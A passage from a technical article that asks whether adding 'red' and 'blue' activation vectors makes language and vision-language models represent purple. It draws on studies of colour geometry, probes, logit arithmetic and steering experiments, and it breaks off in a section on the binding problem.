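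The average of red and blue is a dull magenta if distance from the centre represents saturation, or a magenta that is only weakly present if distance represents how strongly the colour is present. In the circles that Engels and colleagues found, the radius reflected a general intensity, and when they moved Mistral 7B's weekday representation around inside its circle, the angle determined which day the model named. If colour worked like this, the model could still name magenta when the average lies at half the radius.

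Intensity also has its own direction, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole shape is best thought of as a cone. On a cone, adding red and blue doubles the intensity without doubling the radius, so the sum lies inside the cone instead of on its surface. If the intensity component and the radius are equal in size, the sum has a similarity of 0.95 with magenta and 0.79 with red. The sum is still closest to magenta, but no steering strength makes it identical to the model's vector for magenta.

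### A curve that bends through many dimensions

A circle in a two-dimensional plot may be a partial view of a more complicated shape. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted Mistral 7B's representations of days and months in three dimensions and found that the loops also rise and fall along the third. Colour names form a similar bent loop in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Goodfire's *Stories in Space* describes emotions as lying along a curved structure too, so the pattern may extend beyond calendars and colours.

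Modell and colleagues suggest that bending is useful because later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activation's entries. Let z be a colour's position between red (z = 0) and blue (z = 1), with purple at 0.5. If the model stores only z, every weighted sum rises or falls steadily from red to blue, so none can peak at purple. If it stores both z and z², the weighted sum z − z² is 0 at red, 0.25 at purple and 0 at blue, so the model can use it to detect purple.

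The same bend moves purple away from the average of red and blue. Red is at (0, 0), blue at (1, 1) and purple at (0.5, 0.25), while the average is at (0.5, 0.5). The purple detector, z − z², subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so it gives 0 at the average. In any geometry, a detector that computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and gives 0 for both red and blue also gives 0 for their sum and their average.

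Modell and colleagues model a concept such as colour as a set of values with distances between them, where each value has its own direction in activation space. Their main assumption is that, for values close together, cosine similarity decreases as a smooth function of squared distance. They prove that lengths along the curve formed by these directions are then proportional to distances in the concept, so the shortest path along the curve from red to blue passes through the colours in between. The straight line from red to blue generally leaves the curve.

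Since the theory leaves open how similarity falls over longer distances, a prediction for red and blue needs another assumption. Suppose that it falls as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, function of distance d with width σ:

similarity = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

If red and blue are a distance D apart and purple is halfway between them, the rule becomes

2 exp(−D² / 8σ²) > 1 + exp(−D² / 2σ²)

This holds when D is less than about 2.2σ.

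| Distance from red to blue | Similarity of the sum with purple | Similarity of the sum with red or blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 2σ | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 3σ | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 4σ | 0.19 | 0.71 |

Over short distances the curve is nearly straight, so the sum of two colours lies close to the intermediate colour. If red and blue are far apart on the curve, they are almost perpendicular, and their sum behaves as it would if every colour had a separate direction. The sum of crimson and scarlet would therefore probably be close to an intermediate red, while the sum of red and blue may or may not be close to purple. The sum can be closest to purple only up to a distance of 2.2σ between red and blue, where purple has a similarity of 0.54 with each. If the measured similarities were lower, we would not expect the sum to be closest to purple under this assumption.

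The theorem implies that, with a Gaussian and colour vectors of length 1, a distance of σ corresponds to a length of 1 along the curve. The sum is therefore closest to purple only if the curve from red to blue is shorter than 2.2. On a flat circle of radius 1, the sum is closest to purple up to a length of 3.14, where red and blue are opposite each other.

The point halfway along a curve may also differ from the midpoint people expect. Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2 spaces recent years more widely than early ones. For the years 1900 to 1999, distances along the curve closely matched differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the halfway point between 1900 and 1999 is about 1970 rather than 1950. If a model also spaced hues unevenly, the halfway point between red and blue might be pink or violet.

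For steering, Modell and colleagues propose learning the map from a concept's values to points on the curve. A researcher who wanted purple would then use purple's own point instead of adding red and blue.

### Adding vectors near the output

Near the output, the effect of a sum follows without any assumption about cosines. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the final activation and the token's stored vector. Adding a concept vector to the final activation raises or lowers each logit by a fixed amount, whatever the text. Since a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, adding logits multiplies probabilities. For a word y,

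P(y with both) ∝ P(y with red) × P(y with blue) / P(y without steering)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Using the average of the two vectors instead gives the geometric mean of the two steered distributions, again rescaled to add up to 1. Alternation corresponds to the ordinary mean, as if the model used the red vector in half of the samples and the blue vector in the other half.

Park and colleagues measured such shifts. Adding a vector for the contrast between plants and animals changed the difference in logits between plant words and animal words by 5.1 on average. The same vector changed the difference between mammal words and reptile words by an average of −0.06, although individual pairs varied by about 1.2 either way.

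Suppose that the red vector raises the logits of "red", "purple" and "blue" by 6, 4 and 1, and that the blue vector raises them by 1, 4 and 6. Together they raise the three by 7, 8 and 7. If the words started out equally likely, "purple" gets

e⁸ / (e⁷ + e⁸ + e⁷) = 58 per cent

of the probability among the three. Under either vector alone it would get 12 per cent. Now let each vector raise "purple" by 3 instead of 4. The totals are 7, 6 and 7, and purple's share is about 16 per cent. That is still more than the 5 per cent it would get under one vector alone, but "red" and "blue" would each get 42 per cent, so most samples would name one of them.

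The threshold is 3.5, the average of 6 and 1. If the stored vector for "purple" were exactly the average of those for "red" and "blue", its logit would always be the average of theirs and could never exceed both. In a model that can score "purple" above both, the stored vector for "purple" must therefore differ from that average. For "purple" to score highest when the red and blue vectors are added, the two together must raise its logit by more than they raise the logit of "red" or "blue". This is the cosine rule with changes in logits in place of similarities.

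Stronger steering widens the gap between "purple" and the other two words. Doubling both vectors moves purple's share from 58 to 79 per cent in the first example, and from 16 to 6 per cent in the second. The shares also depend on the starting probabilities. If "purple" began only a tenth as likely as each of the other two words, its 58 per cent would fall to 12 per cent. These figures apply only to vectors added after the model's last rescaling step.

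In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain addition in older word vectors. Their skip-gram model learned a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. These vectors are related to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, so adding two word vectors corresponds to multiplying two distributions over surrounding words. The product works like a logical "and", because a word scores highly only if both vectors make it likely. If "Volga River" often appears in the same sentences as "Russian" and "river", the sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river" is close to the vector for "Volga River". *Aligning Packed Dependency Trees* (2016) compares this to an earlier model by Mitchell and Lapata, which combined words by multiplying their vectors entry by entry.

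"Volga" shares contexts with both "Russia" and "river", although the Volga is not halfway between the two. Similarly, "purple" often occurs near both "red" and "blue", but so do "white", "flag" and "stripes". Adding the vectors for red and blue near the output could therefore produce a word associated with both that isn't a colour between them.

### Composition and superposition

All these calculations assume that the sum of two colour vectors represents something related to colour. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, distinguishes two ways networks can spread information over many neurons, composition and superposition. Only composition makes sums meaningful. In composition, independent features combine, so "green" and "square" together represent a green square. In superposition, features share neurons in overlapping patterns.

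Olah illustrates the difference with examples of coloured shapes from Thorpe (1989). One code has a separate neuron for every coloured shape, so it can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. A linear probe trained on this code would find a red direction even though no feature in the code stands for red alone. Adding the probe's red and blue directions would activate the neurons for red shapes and blue shapes, but not those for purple shapes. At the other extreme, a dense code labels all the coloured shapes with four on–off neurons, which have 16 possible patterns. Such a code generally can't represent things between its features, such as a "purple square with rounded corners".

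The two strategies use the same space, so more room for one leaves less for the other. According to Olah, m neurons can store m features that combine freely, or exponentially many features if no two occur together. Features that can't occur together, such as the colours of a single surface, are therefore good candidates for superposition.

In one of Thorpe's codes, which mixes the two strategies, neurons A and B together stand for green. If A and C stand for red, and B and C for blue, then turning on red and blue activates all three neurons, including both that stand for green. As vectors, the sum has a similarity of 0.87 with red and blue and 0.58 with green, although red and blue don't mix to make green. A model with thousands of dimensions can keep most overlaps much smaller than this. But if red and blue rarely apply at the same position in its training text, training does little to keep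 their sum from overlapping with other features, and steering with that sum could produce an unrelated word.

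## How colours are arranged inside models trained on text

A model trained only on text can learn about the difference between red and blue only from what people write, including which things they call red and what they say about mixing paint. Since 2021, several teams have compared how such models arrange colours with how people perceive them. Their results vary with the colour names they chose and how they measured agreement.

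### Colour words compared with CIELAB

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) matched single-word colour terms to standardised colour chips with known CIELAB coordinates. They used two methods to compare the terms' representations in text-trained models with the chips' coordinates.

One was a linear mapping, which predicts CIELAB coordinates from the model's vectors. If X holds one vector per row and Y holds the matching coordinates, the method looks for the weights W that minimise

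‖XW − Y‖² + α‖W‖₁

The first term is the prediction error, and the second keeps the weights small. The result is a linear probe with three outputs, one for each CIELAB axis.

The other method, representational similarity analysis, fits no weights. For each colour term, it ranks the other terms by their similarity to it, once in the model and once in CIELAB, and measures how well the two rankings agree. The measure is Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the ranking for red, from most to least similar, is orange, purple, blue in CIELAB and purple, orange, blue in the model. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is in the opposite order, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

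A linear mapping can succeed even if colour occupies only a small part of the vector, because the mapping can give the rest little or no weight. Similarity analysis compares whole vectors, so it gives a high score only if colour accounts for much of how they differ.

Abdou and colleagues found a significant correspondence between the arrangement of colours in language models and their arrangement in CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception. On average, warm colours matched their CIELAB positions better than cool ones did. If newer models share this difference, a vector for red may reflect perceived colour more faithfully than a vector for blue.

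Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, tested whether the match holds for less standard colour names. They collected 953,522 pairs of colours and English names from a website where users name colours freely, with names such as "dark apple" and "mathematically perfect purple". They scored each name for subjectivity and concreteness, and measured alignment in three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and T5).

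Alignment was low overall and fell as the colour names became more subjective. fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, performed strongly in comparison, as it had for Abdou and colleagues. So simple statistics about which words occur together capture much of the structure.

In a smaller test on names for yellows, the alignment score was 0.811 for names about the sun and 0.737 for names about bananas, but it fell to 0.453 when the team pooled these two groups with names about taxis. The models probably separated taxis from bananas more sharply than one shade of yellow from another.

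The same models did well when Loyola and colleagues showed them a few completed comparisons between colour names and had them fill in another with a word such as "darker" or "lighter". Subjective names hardly affected this result. Some of the success could come from guessing common comparatives, but the result suggests that a model can have information about how two colours compare even when its vectors align poorly with CIELAB.

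### Rotating the colour space

A language model's training text contains many tables that pair colour names with RGB codes, so correct answers about RGB could come from memory. Patel and Pavlick (2022) controlled for this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* by rotating the RGB codes of 367 named colours together 90, 180 or 270 degrees around a fixed axis. "Red" then had an unfamiliar code, but the distances between colours stayed the same. In another condition, they shuffled the names among the codes, which destroyed this structure.

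The prompt listed colour codes with their names, and the model then had to name a new code. In the main test, the examples were three primary colours, three secondary colours and 57 others close to one colour, such as red, so the model had to generalise to other parts of the colour space. In an easier version, the team chose the examples at random from the whole space. The table gives the results for GPT-3, the largest of five models, with 175 billion parameters.

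| Examples in the prompt | Measure | Original codes | Rotated codes | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly near one colour | Correct in top three answers | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| Mostly near one colour | Top answer correct | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Random | Correct in top three answers | 63% | 63% | 12% |
| Random | Top answer correct | 42% | 41% | 14% |

GPT-3 did about as well with rotated codes as with the originals, so memorised tables cannot explain its performance. Its wrong answers also tended to be close to the right colour. The average RGB distance between the colour it named and the right one was 96, compared with 175 for colour names picked at random. The four smaller models, all versions of GPT-2, did much worse.

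However, the scoring was lenient, counting "green" as correct for "dark green". A model could therefore score well by finding the example with the closest code and repeating its name. This strategy would still work after rotation, which preserves distances, but not after shuffling. It can't explain every correct answer, because GPT-3 sometimes produced names that were not in the prompt, such as "violet". But the rotation test is still weaker evidence for a learned colour space than the similar scores suggest.

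Patel and Pavlick also tested combinations, using compass directions instead of colours. After seeing examples of north, south, east and west on a small grid, GPT-3 had to name positions such as northeast. The right answer was among its top three only 23 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent with shuffled names. When the examples covered north, east and northeast, the figure was 60 per cent for the opposite corner of the grid. So a model can see examples of two concepts and still fail to name their combination until it has seen that combinations are possible answers. These experiments measured the model's answers to prompts, not its activations, so they don't show how it would respond to the sum of two vectors.

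### A ring of hues in text embeddings

Modell and colleagues found direct evidence of a colour circle in OpenAI's text-embedding model. They inserted colour names from a large online survey into a fixed template that stated an object's colour and then asked what colour the object was. When reduced from 3,072 dimensions to three, the resulting vectors form a loop that runs from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red.

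Purple closes the loop between red and blue, as it does on the hue circle, although the rainbow has no purple between them. A model can evidently learn this placement from written language alone.

But the method favoured hue, because the template kept everything except the colour name constant, and the researchers removed pale, greyish and very bright colours, along with names that did not obviously refer to a colour, such as those of fruits. They also found structure in the dimensions that the plot leaves out. Distances along the loop matched distances around a hue circle only loosely, and Modell and colleagues call the match "weakly plausible", a more cautious verdict than they gave for dates. The vectors are also the final output of an embedding model, and a chat model's residual stream, where steering takes place, may arrange colours differently.

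### Layer by layer in recent models

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, examined the residual streams of six models. Five are text-only: Gemma-2 in two sizes, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The sixth, PaliGemma2-3B, also takes images. The researchers used one dataset of 8,521 mostly practical colour descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages, and another of 21,364 more fanciful ones in six languages. They also used 122 Munsell chips, which are standardised colour samples.

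For each description, they averaged the activations over its tokens at every layer. They then measured kernel alignment, which works in four steps:

1. Compute the distance D between every pair of descriptions in the model, and convert it to a similarity, exp(−D² / 2σ²), where σ is the median distance.
2. Do the same with the CIELAB distances between the corresponding colours.
3. Centre both tables of similarities and scale them to the same overall size.
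4. Multiply the tables entry by entry and add up the results.

Identical patterns score 1. Like similarity analysis, the method uses whole vectors and fits no weights.

For natural descriptions, the scores were between 0.0 and 0.2. They peaked between layers 0 and 6 and fell by about 80 per cent by the last layer. The Munsell chips had higher scores and kept more of their alignment in deep layers.

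Part of the Munsell advantage came from the size of the dataset. When the team cut the English descriptions down to random samples of 122, the peak scores were between 0.20 and 0.26 and the last-layer scores between 0.08 and 0.17. Small samples score higher because each description is perfectly similar to itself in both tables. This keeps the score above zero even if a model places every description equally far from every other, so that its distances contain no information about colour. A rough calculation, which assumes that the colours form a bell-shaped cloud in CIELAB, puts the score for such a model at about 0.23 for 122 descriptions and 0.08 for 1,000.

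By that standard, the peaks in the small samples are no higher than equal spacing would produce. The evidence for real structure comes from larger samples of up to 1,000 descriptions, where the five text-only models peaked between 0.19 and 0.22, well above 0.08. Their last-layer scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 and were mostly below 0.08.

The kind of description mattered more than the model. Loyola and colleagues split the English descriptions by whether they contained one of the eleven basic colour terms, such as "red" or "purple". The table leaves out the smaller Gemma model, for which they used only 27 descriptions of each kind.

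| Model | Peak, basic term | Peak, no basic term | Last layer, basic term | Last layer, no basic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Loyola and colleagues infer that basic terms anchor the perceptual structure, but a simpler effect of shared words may contribute. "Dark green" and "bright green" name similar colours, and their activations are similar because both contain the word "green". Descriptions would therefore cluster by colour even if the vectors for "green", "red" and "purple" were all perpendicular to each other. The higher scores are compatible with both a hue circle and a separate direction for each colour.

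The location of the peak supports this interpretation. Llama, Mistral and Qwen all peaked at layer 0, which holds the stored token vectors before the model has processed them. Averaging over the tokens of "yellow-green" at this layer just averages the vectors for its parts, so the result is bound to be similar to both yellow and green, whatever the model has learned. A score for compound names alone would therefore be weak evidence that the model treats yellow-green as an intermediate colour.

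Using only the last token of each description lowered the peak from 0.22 to 0.04 in Mistral but raised it slightly in Llama and Qwen. Colour vectors built from the last token may therefore be arranged differently from averaged ones.

The arrangement of colours matched more closely between languages than it matched human perception. The average alignment between the same colours in two languages was 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that models learn a geometry of colour language rather than of colour perception. They attribute the decline in later layers partly to compression into fewer directions and partly to the demands of predicting the next word. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is correlational.

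The study included PaliGemma2 to see whether training on images changes the arrangement. The model showed the same decline in agreement between languages, from 0.56 to 0.34. The study leaves open whether training on images brings the model's colours closer to CIELAB.

### How a probe can succeed when alignment is weak

In the same study, Loyola and colleagues trained linear probes to sort descriptions into warm and cool colours, and the probes' high accuracy seems to contradict the low alignment. A probe on Mistral's layer 6 activations was 96.7 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was 95.0 per cent for Llama and 90.8 per cent for Qwen.

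These findings are compatible because a probe needs only one useful direction. Suppose differences in wording put any two descriptions a squared distance of 96 apart, and warm and cool descriptions also differ by 2 along a single direction. The squared distance is then 96 within each group and 100 between the groups. A method that compares whole vectors would barely detect the difference, while a probe that uses only that direction would sort every description correctly.

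If every colour word had a direction perpendicular to all the others, a probe could separate the warm words from the cool ones by adding up the warm words' directions. It could separate any other two groups just as well, such as red, green and brown from the rest. High accuracy at sorting colours into two groups therefore doesn't favour a circle over a simplex.

The task may also omit pure blue and purple. It defines warm hues as 330 to 90 degrees, passing through 0, and cool hues as 90 to 270. If these are CIELAB angles, as the accompanying saturation threshold suggests, neither range includes pure screen blue (about 306 degrees) or the standard web purple (about 328).

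Loyola and colleagues argue that alignment predicts performance, and that probes work best at the layers where alignment peaks. Their evidence is mixed. In Llama, alignment and warm–cool accuracy on the fanciful names correlated at 0.70 across layers. But only 15 of the 120 correlations they computed were statistically significant, with an average size of 0.38. In Mistral, alignment peaked at layer 0, while the probe did best at layer 6.

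### A transformer trained only to mix colours

The clearest colour space in a text-trained transformer comes from an informal 2026 experiment on an artificial task. Researchers trained small transformers on equations such as "red + blue = purple", using a vocabulary of 216 colours made from six levels each of red, green and blue. Each colour was an arbitrary token, and the models were not given its RGB values. They learned to predict the answers accurately, including for pairs of colours they had never seen together.

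The researchers then trained linear probes to read RGB values from the colour tokens' 64-dimensional vectors. For each colour, they trained a probe on the other 215 and used it to predict the RGB values of the one left out. The predictions for the left-out colours formed a recognisable RGB cube, so each colour's vector must have been in roughly the right place relative to the others.

This is good evidence that a transformer can infer a colour space from symbols alone, but weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because these models had only mixing to learn. Every training example favoured an arrangement of colours that helps to predict mixtures, and RGB coordinates are the most compact such arrangement. In ordinary text, sentences about mixing red with blue are rare, and a model also has to use "red" to predict words about wine, anger, traffic lights and political parties.

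The cube also does not show that the model mixes colours by adding their vectors. The plus sign in the equations is a token like any other, so its presence is not evidence of vector addition. The two colours in an equation occupy different positions in the text, so attention must first bring information about them together. The MLPs can then combine this information non-linearly, for instance by responding to particular pairs of colour ranges. The model probably has not memorised a table of pairs, since it succeeds on unseen pairs, but many other procedures would give the same answers.

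The researchers also trained versions in which they used labels on about 0.12 per cent of the training lines to move the red direction to a chosen dimension. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the original. They said they would try steering next, starting by removing the red direction to see whether equations involving red would fail, which would show whether the model uses that direction. To test whether red plus blue acts as purple, researchers would instead need to replace an operand's vector with the combined one and check the answer.

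### From arrangement to sums

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a philosophical account, proposes that an internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Probes and alignment scores mainly provide evidence about the first condition.

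A linear probe can mislead researchers about sums and averages of activations. Suppose that a probe maps red's activation to (255, 0, 0) and blue's to (0, 0, 255). Because the probe is linear, it must map the average of the two activations to the average of these codes, about (128, 0, 128), which is purple. It would do this even if the average were far from the model's own activation for purple. A probe trained on CIELAB coordinates would map the same average to a deep magenta, so the result depends on the colour space that the researchers chose.

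A ring or cube therefore isn't enough to predict what the sum will resemble. It also matters how much of each colour vector belongs to the ring. Suppose that hues lie on a flat circle, with red and blue 120 degrees apart and purple halfway between them. Let this circle account for a share q of each vector's squared length, and let the rest be unique to each colour and perpendicular to everything else. Red and blue then have a cosine similarity of −q/2, and purple has a similarity of q/2 with each. By the cosine rule from the previous section, the sum is closest to purple only if

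q > 1 − q/2

which means that q must be more than two thirds.

If the circle accounts for only half of the squared length, the sum of the red and blue vectors has a similarity of 0.41 with purple and 0.61 with both red and blue. Without noise, a linear probe could still recover every hue perfectly, and a plot of the circle's two dimensions would show a perfect ring.

None of these studies measured q for colour vectors in a language model's residual stream. Loyola and colleagues found weak alignment, which suggests that colour accounts for a small share of what distinguishes individual descriptions. Averaging over many contexts should raise that share, but it would not remove associations that always accompany a colour word, such as blood with red or sky with blue. These associations might still keep the sum of the red and blue vectors closer to red and blue than to purple.

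## Colour vectors in models that see images

The clearest evidence that colour vectors can change a model's answers comes from vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. A vision encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector, and a further layer converts that vector into an activation of the size the language model uses. The language model then processes the image's activations along with those of the user's question. Savietto and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B, each of which turned an image of 448 × 448 pixels into 256 activations.

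### Swapping red for blue

The team edited these activations so that the models would describe a red object as blue. If r and b are the centred red and blue vectors, both scaled to length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (h·r)r + (h·r)b

The dot product h·r measures how far the activation extends in the red direction. The second term removes that red component, and the third adds the same amount of blue. This is equivalent to steering with the vector b − r at a strength that varies between patches. A patch that shows a red petal may change a lot, while a patch whose activation is perpendicular to r doesn't change at all. Because the edit removes red as it adds blue, it tests whether one colour can replace another, not what the two produce together.

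Savietto and colleagues tried this on 60 photographs, ten for each of six colours. They asked the model to name the object's colour in one word, then asked again while swapping that colour for each of the other five. They counted an edit as successful if the model named the new colour.

| Source of the colour vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroids | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
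| Linear probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |

The centroids came from computer-drawn shapes with a single RGB value for each colour, but they worked on photographs with shadows and varied shades, so they must capture something broader than one shade. However, the scoring accepted only the six colour names, not more specific answers such as "lime". An edit that made a model answer "magenta" would have counted as a failure, so the success rates can't show how often a swap produced an in-between colour.

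The probes steered badly even though they detected colours in new images with at least 99.6 per cent accuracy. Savietto and colleagues attribute this to the shortcuts that probes can learn. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison between probes and centroids doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the probes were trained on crowded scenes and the centroids came from images of single shapes.

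*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* suggests another possible cause. A network may store several vectors for the same concept, such as one for a position's own content and another for content copied from a neighbouring position. A probe could rely on the copy, while steering works only if it changes the original. Accurate detection may also not depend on what a model has learned. In tests with drawings of faces, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) found that probes could read skin colour just as well from an untrained vision encoder as from a trained one.

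The strength of a colour component also depends on the prompt. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) measured centred colour and shape vectors in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Putting a prompt to focus on colour before the image increased the colour component of an object's activations more than the shape component. Combining two colours may therefore have a stronger effect when the prompt asks about colour.

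### When ink competes with a word

Colour vectors worked much less well in an experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Stroop test from psychology, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The 100 images showed ten colour words, each in ten ink colours. When the word and ink colour differed, CLIP matched 97.8 per cent of images to the right word but only 20 per cent to the right ink colour.

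CLIP represents a whole image with one vector, called an embedding. Teker and colleagues edited this embedding by subtracting an average vector for the original colour and adding one for the target colour. They counted an edit as successful if the resulting embedding was more similar to a sentence describing the target than to one describing the original.

| Edit | Success | Average lead of target over original |
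|---|---|---|
| Ink colour | 36.7% | −0.002 |
| Word | 100% | 0.093 |
| Both | 100% | 0.117 |

Even 36.7 per cent may overstate the effect of the ink edit, since CLIP often failed to match an unedited image to its own ink colour. The combined edit adds two related vectors, but both are for blue (blue ink and the word "blue"), and the team attributes nearly all of the success to the word.

Teker and colleagues attribute the difference to the vectors themselves. The ink vectors were less than half as long as the word vectors, and the average cosine similarity between any two ink vectors was about 0.79. That similarity is weak evidence that CLIP confuses the colours, because the team doesn't describe centring the vectors. According to the main text, the averages for red ink and blue ink each cover images of all ten words, so both include the same words and white background. This shared part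 cancels when one average replaces the other, so it can't explain why the edits failed, but a small difference between the two averages could.

According to the appendix, however, the vectors came only from images whose word and ink colour matched, so averaging over those images could not separate the ink colour from the word.

*Free-Lunch Color-Texture Disentanglement for Stylized Image Generation* (2025) isolated colour more carefully by subtracting the embedding of each image's greyscale version from the embedding of the original. The resulting vectors for blue images were close to pure blue and far from red and green. The 0.79 therefore probably reflects how the researchers built the vectors as much as how CLIP represents colour.

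### A ring of a hundred hues

Savietto and colleagues drew 100 squares with evenly spaced hues to study the colours between the named ones, and made a centred vector for each square. The vectors form a closed but uneven ring in which the greens bunch together. The arrangement is similar in all three models, whose tables of similarities correlate at 0.93 to 0.98.

The team compares the bunching to categorical perception in people, who tend to find two shades more alike when they belong to the same category. They suggest that the language model's vocabulary warps the ring, but leave the cause open. Another explanation is that equal steps in screen hue look smaller among greens than elsewhere. Comparing the ring with CIELAB distances would help separate the effects of naming and perception.

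If the vectors for purple also cluster together, they may be further from those for red and blue than they would be if the hues were evenly spaced. The sum of the red and blue vectors would then be less similar to the purple vectors.

Similarity between two hues falls steadily until they are about 90 degrees apart. It then reaches a minimum and rises again in what the paper calls ripples. On a flat circle it would fall all the way to 180 degrees, so the ring must bend through more than two dimensions. The simplest ring with such a rise combines a flat circle with a second circle that the hues go round twice. If the second circle has a share a of each vector's squared length, two hues separated by an angle Δ have a similarity of

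(1 − a) cos Δ + a cos 2Δ

Red and blue are 120 degrees apart in screen hue, with magenta 60 degrees from each. Magenta's similarity to each is ½ − a, while red and blue have a similarity of −½ whatever the value of a. By the cosine rule, the sum of red and blue is closest to magenta only if a is less than ¼. The rise first appears when a exceeds ⅕, so a ring with a visible rise may have a value of a near or above ¼, where the sum is no longer closest to the colour in between. The measured ripples are more complicated than this formula, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't establish what happens in these models. Savietto and colleagues did not test blends of colour vectors.

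Some evidence suggests that the ring affects the models' answers. The team showed each model several lettered squares and asked which was closest in colour to another square. They measured confidence as the top answer's score minus the average score of the others. Similarity between the colour vectors predicted this confidence better than distance in hue did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 compared with 0.60 to 0.66. The two measures predicted which square the model chose about equally well.

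### A colour plus a shape

Savietto and colleagues also made vectors for 36 coloured shapes, such as a red square and a blue triangle, from 81 images of each. Unlike red and blue, a colour and a shape can belong to the same object.

The similarities between the 36 vectors form a pattern of blocks. Two objects that share a colour or a shape have more similar vectors than two that share neither, and it hardly matters which colour or shape they share. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL. Their similarities correlated at 0.93 with an idealised pattern in which objects reuse the same colour and shape codes, and at 0.63 with one in which every combination has its own code.

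Such blocks would appear if each vector were the sum of a colour part and a shape part. Suppose the two parts are perpendicular and equally long, and the colours are all equally different from one another, as are the shapes. After centring, two objects that share one feature have a similarity of 0.4, and two that share neither have −0.2. If half of each vector's squared length instead comes from a third part, specific to the combination of colour and shape, the similarities become 0.1 and −0.08, which would still produce blocks. The pattern is therefore good evidence that colour and shape contribute separately to the vector, but not that they account for all of it.

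The team then used the vectors to swap one object for another in pictures with several shapes. Swapping a red square for a blue triangle counted as a success only if the model reported a blue triangle, no longer reported a red square, and still reported a third object that the edit was not meant to change.

| Source of the vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroids | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
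| Probes that weight the patches | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, limited to ten dimensions | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Probes that average the patches | 53.5% | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| The same, limited to ten dimensions | 37.8% | 3.0% | 20.8% |

Savietto and colleagues take the centroids' success in Qwen and Gemma as evidence that the models combine features by addition, but this doesn't follow. The red square vector came from images of whole red squares, so the swap could work just as well if the model had an unrelated direction for every coloured shape. The study doesn't report a direct test, which would derive a red vector from images of other red shapes and a square vector from images of squares in other colours, add the two, and steer with the result.

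The restricted probes are better evidence. If each vector is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, the six centred colour parts span five dimensions and the six centred shape parts span another five, so all 36 vectors fit in ten dimensions. If the 36 centred vectors were unrelated, they would need 35. When the researchers kept only the ten dimensions along which the probe vectors varied most, the probes that weight the patches steered all three models much better.

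But these ten dimensions are not necessarily the additive ones, and discarding the rest would also remove noise. The averaging probes also weaken the case, because the same restriction helped them in Gemma but hurt them in Qwen, where success fell from 53.5 to 37.8 per cent.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect vectors for colour and shape to add. They prove that, under certain training conditions, linear classifiers trained on some combinations of features can work on all combinations only if each representation is a sum with one part for each attribute, such as colour or shape. The argument does not extend to red plus blue, because an input in their framework has only one value for each attribute, so the sum for a single object never includes two colours.

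Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tested additivity more directly in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, using CLIP embeddings of scenes with two objects. They estimated a vector for each object and measured how much of the variance in these vectors a sum of colour and shape vectors could explain. For images, the sum explained 35 per cent of the variance, or 83 per cent with a separate average for each position in the scene. The figures for an untrained encoder were 25 and 57 per cent, so learning accounts for only part of the fit.

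After the researchers subtracted the colour and shape vectors from the image embeddings, probes identified individual features only 5 per cent of the time but whole objects 85 per cent of the time. In CLIP, then, most of the information about which colour goes with which shape can survive without the additive colour and shape vectors.

### The binding problem

A purely additive code can't store that information. Addition ignores order, so

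red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle

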